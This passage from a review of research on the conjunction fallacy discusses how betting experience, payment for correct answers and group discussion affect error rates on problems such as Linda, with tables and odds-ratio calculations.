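In *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, Tentori cites both betting studies and writes that real bets lower the error rate, but that most participants still commit the fallacy. This is a fair description of the 2002 study if it counts everyone who erred at least once, but the bettors at Rice were wrong on only 36% of the items.

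### Football bettors

Regular gamblers have practice at judging combined bets and lose their own money when they judge badly. In *Overconfidence bias and conjunction fallacy in predicting outcomes of football matches*, Erceg and Galic (2013) compared 67 men who often bet on sport with 63 who seldom or never did. The men judged imaginary tickets on real matches due that week, first 74 single results and then 40 pairs of results. Erceg and Galic stressed in the instructions that a pair would win only if both results came true. Half the men estimated how many times out of 100 a ticket would win, and the others said whether it would win and how confident they were.

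A man made an error if, for example, he expected Everton to win 40 times out of 100 but Everton and Barcelona both to win 65 times. The frequent bettors made this error on 49% of the pairs when they gave their confidence and 53% when they estimated frequencies. For the others, the figures were 43% and 36%. Betting experience was therefore associated with more errors, even though the frequent bettors predicted match results slightly better. They were also older and less educated on average, but adjusting for these differences did not change the conclusion.

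One explanation is that people average the chances of two results when they should multiply them. Erceg and Galic give an example with Linda in which a person gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.2 and "feminist" a probability of 0.8, with more weight on the less likely part:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

The answer is nearly twice the probability of "bank teller". Averaging would also explain an earlier football study, in which an unlikely result seemed more likely when a ticket paired it with a strong favourite, but not when the ticket paired it with another unlikely result. Tentori's violinist problem is evidence against averaging as a general explanation, because people made fewer errors with the more probable detail.

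The football figures should be read with some caution because nobody staked any money. The men also judged each pair of matches long after judging the single matches, and they could not look back at their earlier answers. The frequent bettors erred on about half of the pairs, a rate that random noise alone could produce. The study is better evidence that betting experience does not protect people from the fallacy than that gamblers systematically favour combined bets.

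People do much better when someone tells them the chances. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites an experiment by Fisk and Slattery about a game with poker chips. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag, and a team of two wins only if both members draw one. In one version, the single player and one member of the team each have 2 blue chips out of 10, and the other member has 8. The team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, against 20% for the single player, but 29% of adults chose the team. When the single player was likely to win, only 9% made this mistake. These adults had a harder task than the bettors in one respect, because the single player is not on the team. The team can win when the single player loses, so the dominance argument does not apply.

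## Payment for correct answers and discussion in groups

Bets reward good judgement only loosely, and economists often pay for correct answers instead. Charness and colleagues paid for correct answers to the two-statement Linda problem and let some students discuss it before answering.

### The 2010 experiment

Charness and his co-authors recruited the 361 students from the University of California, Santa Barbara, excluding psychology majors because they might have met the problem before. Some students received $2 for filling in the sheet. Others were told that the question had a correct answer and that anyone who chose it would get $4. Students answered alone, in pairs or in trios. Group members could discuss the problem quietly for as long as they liked before each marked an answer, which did not have to match the others'.

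| | $2 for taking part | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50 of 86 (58.1%) | 31 of 94 (33.0%) |
| In pairs | 27 of 56 (48.2%) | 5 of 38 (13.2%) |
| In trios | 10 of 39 (25.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |

*Students who chose the conjunction.*

Charness and colleagues compare their fallacy rate of 58.1% with the 85% reported in 1983 and conclude that the fallacy is much less common than Tversky and Kahneman's results indicate. But both figures come from students who answered alone and without payment for correct answers, so neither payment nor discussion can explain the 27-point gap. The two groups were tested in different countries, about 25 years apart.

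Error rates can differ by more than this even within one university. Marshall and Meins gave the same three stories, including Linda, to psychology undergraduates in two of their studies. The stories' error rates ranged from 22% to 34% in one study and from 67% to 74% in the other. They found no obvious explanation for the difference between the studies. The comparisons within the 2010 table are therefore more informative than the comparison with 1983.

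### Money and the news that a correct answer exists

In the 2010 experiment, the students who could earn $4 also knew, unlike the others, that the question had a correct answer. That knowledge alone might help, since someone who had taken "probable" to mean "plausible" could well reconsider. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the payment.

In an earlier study, *The Conjunction Effect*, Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues (2003) asked 251 students in San Diego about Ralph, a dull and somewhat compulsive man. The students rated how likely he was to be a building inspector, to play in a heavy-metal band as a hobby, and to do both. They made an error if they rated the conjunction above either part. The questionnaire came in four versions.

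| What the questionnaire added | Students | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 43.6% |
| "We are interested in seeing how many people can answer this questionnaire correctly" | 46 | 24% |
| The same, and everyone enters a $35 lottery | 75 | 45.3% |
| The same, and only those who answer correctly enter the lottery | 75 | 37.3% |

The differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, and Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues saw no sign that money helped. The low figure of 24% made them wonder whether announcing that a correct answer existed had helped. They tested this with another 211 students, and the announcement made almost no difference. When the conjunction came last in the list, 30.6% erred with the announcement and 31% without it. When it came first, the figures were 55.5% and 58.5%. The announcement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 25-point drop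 among the Santa Barbara students who worked alone, although their task was different because they chose between two statements instead of rating them.

The last two rows of the table give the cleanest test of money. Both groups read the announcement and both had a lottery, but only in the last group did an error cost people their ticket. There, 47 students were right and 28 wrong, compared with 41 and 34 in the other group. One way to compare these results is the odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer in one condition divided by the odds in another:

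(47 ÷ 28) ÷ (41 ÷ 34) = 1.39

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. With so few students, 1.39 is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

A ticket in a $35 lottery is a weak incentive, so Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues ran another experiment with cash. Each of 72 students sat with an experimenter and answered six problems under one of six conditions. In two of the conditions, students earned $3 for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they had been right. Students paid at the end erred on 43% of their answers, while those paid on the spot, by an experimenter holding a stack of dollar bills, erred on 56%. Students who received neither money nor feedback erred on 46%. Performance showed no sign of improving over the six problems, even though a student could have earned the full $18 by giving every statement the same rating, which the conjunction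 rule permits.

This experiment averaged 12 students per condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people know the rule and only need a reason to apply it. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues suggest that people may be averaging the two probabilities. Zizzo, Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues had already raised that possibility in *A violation of the monotonicity axiom* (2000), which examined feedback and payment.

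### How much payment helps

For the Santa Barbara students who worked alone, the odds ratio was 2.8, about twice that in the lottery experiment. In a 2008 working paper, Charness and colleagues explain that they accidentally left the word "single" out of Linda's description in sessions with 433 other students at the same university. Among those who worked alone, 35.8% erred without payment for a correct answer and 28.1% with it, an odds ratio of about 1.4, which is closer to the lottery figure. Payment made no statistically significant difference for individuals, pairs or trios.

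Charness and colleagues corrected these percentages because the sessions without "single" may have included psychology majors. They assumed that 10% of the students already knew the answer and removed them from the count. The uncorrected error rates were 32.2% and 25.3%, which also give an odds ratio of 1.4.

Charness and colleagues think leaving out the word "single" made Linda seem less like a feminist and so made the conjunction less tempting. That may be right, but different students saw the two versions, and they were not randomly assigned. A true odds ratio of about 2 would also fit both results, since the plausible range is roughly 1.5 to 5.2 for the version with "single" and 0.7 to 2.8 for the version without it.

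Payment had a smaller effect in the pooled studies than in the main 2010 result. Yechiam (2024), in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, summarises a meta-analysis that he and a colleague carried out on 11 studies with 3,276 people. The odds ratio was 1.40 in favour of payment. On average, 45% of answers were correct without payment and 55% with it. The effect was small (Cohen's d of 0.19 for all problems and 0.24 for the Linda problem). An effect of this size would have reduced the 58.1% error rate in Santa Barbara to about 50%, rather than the observed 33%.

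Most of the 11 studies found no significant effect on their own, as one would expect if the effect is real but small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55%, an experimenter needs nearly 400 people in each condition. Charness and colleagues had at most 94 people working alone in any condition, and Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues had at most 75 in their lottery experiment. According to Yechiam, the differences between studies were mostly random noise, so the large benefit in 2010 was probably partly due to chance.

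Larger payments did not help more than smaller ones. This would make sense if payment mainly prompts people to take the question seriously, which a few dollars can do. But 11 studies are too few to rule out a modest effect of payment size, and none of the payments described here was very large, even for a student.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of large payments on errors other than the conjunction fallacy, such as ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. They promised some of their 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus worth more than a month's income. These students took about 40% longer to answer but did little or no better than students offered ordinary laboratory payments.

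Marshall and Meins tried to slow people down by having them think aloud instead of paying them. First, 76 psychology undergraduates silently judged three stories about people and played four rounds of the poker-chip game. They then played four more rounds and judged three new stories while saying everything they were thinking. Errors about people fell from an average of 2.11 out of 3 to 1.82, a small but statistically significant drop (d = 0.25). Errors about chips, where the students knew the odds, fell from 1.87 out of 4 to 1.72, which could easily be chance. Marshall and Meins infer that quick judgements by resemblance cause the errors about people but perhaps not those about stated odds.

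The evidence for this contrast is thin. The silent tasks always came first, and the new stories may have been easier. On one of them, about a woman called Lisa, 49% of the students made the error, but on the other two 65% and 68% did, close to the 67% to 74% for the stories judged in silence. In the hardest round of the chip game, errors fell from 72% to 63%, about as much as they did for the stories. Thinking aloud also did not stop most of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students from breaking the rule when they judged only probability.

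### What discussion adds

Groups should do better than individuals even if discussion creates no new insight, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer. Psychologists therefore compare groups with the truth-wins norm, on which a group answers correctly if any one member would have done so alone. A group then fails only if all its members would have failed. If each person errs with probability e, independently of the others, a group of n people errs with probability eⁿ. For the students without payment for a correct answer:

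- pairs: 0.581² = 33.8%, against an observed 48.2%
- trios: 0.581³ = 19.6%, against an observed 25.6%

With payment, the norm predicts error rates of 10.9% for pairs and 3.6% for trios, but the observed rates were 13.2% and 10.4%. The groups did better than individuals but fell short of the norm in all four cases. They fell further short in the version without "single". Without payment, the norm predicts 12.8% for pairs and 4.6% for trios in that version, but the observed rates were 27.0% and 12.3%.

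The table below draws on a footnote in the 2010 article to show where the groups fell short. It compares the final answers of the unpaid groups with those expected if the students had sat together but never spoken.

| | All correct | Mixed | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pairs, expected without discussion | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| 28 pairs, observed | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| 13 trios, expected without discussion | 1 | 9 | 3 |
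| 13 trios, observed | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The number of groups in which everyone was wrong is close to the number expected without discussion. Most of the groups that would have disagreed seem to have settled on the correct answer, as should happen if the argument for it is easy to recognise. The shortfall came partly from the remaining mixed groups, in which only one student ended up with the right answer.

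The norm may also be too demanding for a question with two options, because some people who answer correctly on their own have guessed and have no argument to offer a partner. Suppose only 30% of the students knew the rule, and 83% of the rest chose the conjunction. Individuals would then err 58% of the time, as they did. If those who knew the rule always persuaded their partners, pairs would err 41% of the time and trios 28%. Pairs actually erred 48.2% of the time, which is still somewhat worse, but trios erred 25.6% of the time, which is slightly better.

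Charness and colleagues emphasise that a third person helped more than a second. They suggest that a student who finds the answer is more likely to persuade at least one of two partners than a sole partner, and that the remaining partner then gives in to the majority. The final answers fit this idea, since no trio ended with two correct answers and one wrong one. But the statistical tests treat every student as a separate observation, although 41 of the 47 pairs and 26 of the 29 trios gave unanimous answers, so the 39 students in trios without payment provide little more information than 13 individuals would. If each group counts once, the difference between pairs and trios without payment could well be due to chance, while the advantage of trios over individuals probably is not. In the version without "single", error rates also fell from individuals to pairs to trios, both with and without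 payment, which strengthens the case for discussion.

Seeing other people's answers helps much less than hearing their reasons. Devetag and Calluso (2023), in *The effect of reputation concerns on the conjunction fallacy*, expected public answers to make the fallacy more common, because people would copy a mistaken majority. They asked four Facebook users to send the problem, with Linda renamed Laura, to their friends. Half the friends were invited to reply by private message and half on a page where everyone invited could see earlier answers. The error rate was 32% in private (24 of 74) and 33% in public (69 of 207), and the order of the public answers showed no sign of copying.

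These rates are low for unpaid participants, but the friends read the question before deciding whether to reply. Only 10% of those invited to answer privately did so, compared with 27% of those invited to answer publicly. Devetag and Calluso suggest that people who had found the answer were keen to show it, while those who were unsure stayed silent. If so, one might expect fewer errors in public, where there was a larger audience to impress, but the public error rate was no lower. The study cannot establish how common the error is among Facebook users, because most of those invited did not answer.

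Devetag and Calluso also ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online work platform, where people accepted the job before seeing the question. Everyone earned $0.25, and some could earn another $0.25 for the correct answer.

| | No bonus | Bonus for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | 95 of 136 (70%) | 54 of 103 (52%) |
| Public answers | 86 of 122 (70%) | 63 of 101 (62%) |

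*Workers who chose the conjunction.*

The bonus significantly reduced errors when answers were private but not when they were public, and Devetag and Calluso suggest that the influence of other people's answers cancelled part of the benefit. But the odds ratios were 2.1 in private and 1.4 in public, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The private result does show that a very small payment can be followed by a sizeable improvement, which fits the finding that the amount matters little. Without a bonus, seeing earlier answers neither reduced nor increased errors. Most of those answers were wrong, and people saw only a "1" or "2", with no reason to prefer the correct one.

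### Whether the error matters for economics

Charness and colleagues conclude that the conjunction fallacy is "of little consequence for economic analysis". The best evidence for this comes from the trios paid for correct answers, who could consult each other and got only about one answer in ten wrong. When the description left out the word "single", they got about one in sixteen wrong.

But a third of the students who worked alone for $4 still made the error, even though they had help that investors and home buyers seldom get. They saw the two statements side by side, and the experimenters had told them that one was correct. Being told this may have made little difference in San Diego, but the direct comparison probably helps a good deal. An investor, like the doctor or judge Tversky and Kahneman had in mind, may hear only a detailed story about why a company will succeed and never consider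 the simpler statement that it will succeed, whatever the reason.

The benefit of discussion also depends on someone in the group seeing the correct answer. Under the truth-wins norm, one correct member always persuades the others. If individuals err 85% of the time, as in 1983, groups of three that fully meet this norm will still err 61% of the time. The doctors who ranked symptoms in 1983 had an average error rate of 91%, so groups of three such doctors would still be wrong about 75% of the time under the same norm.
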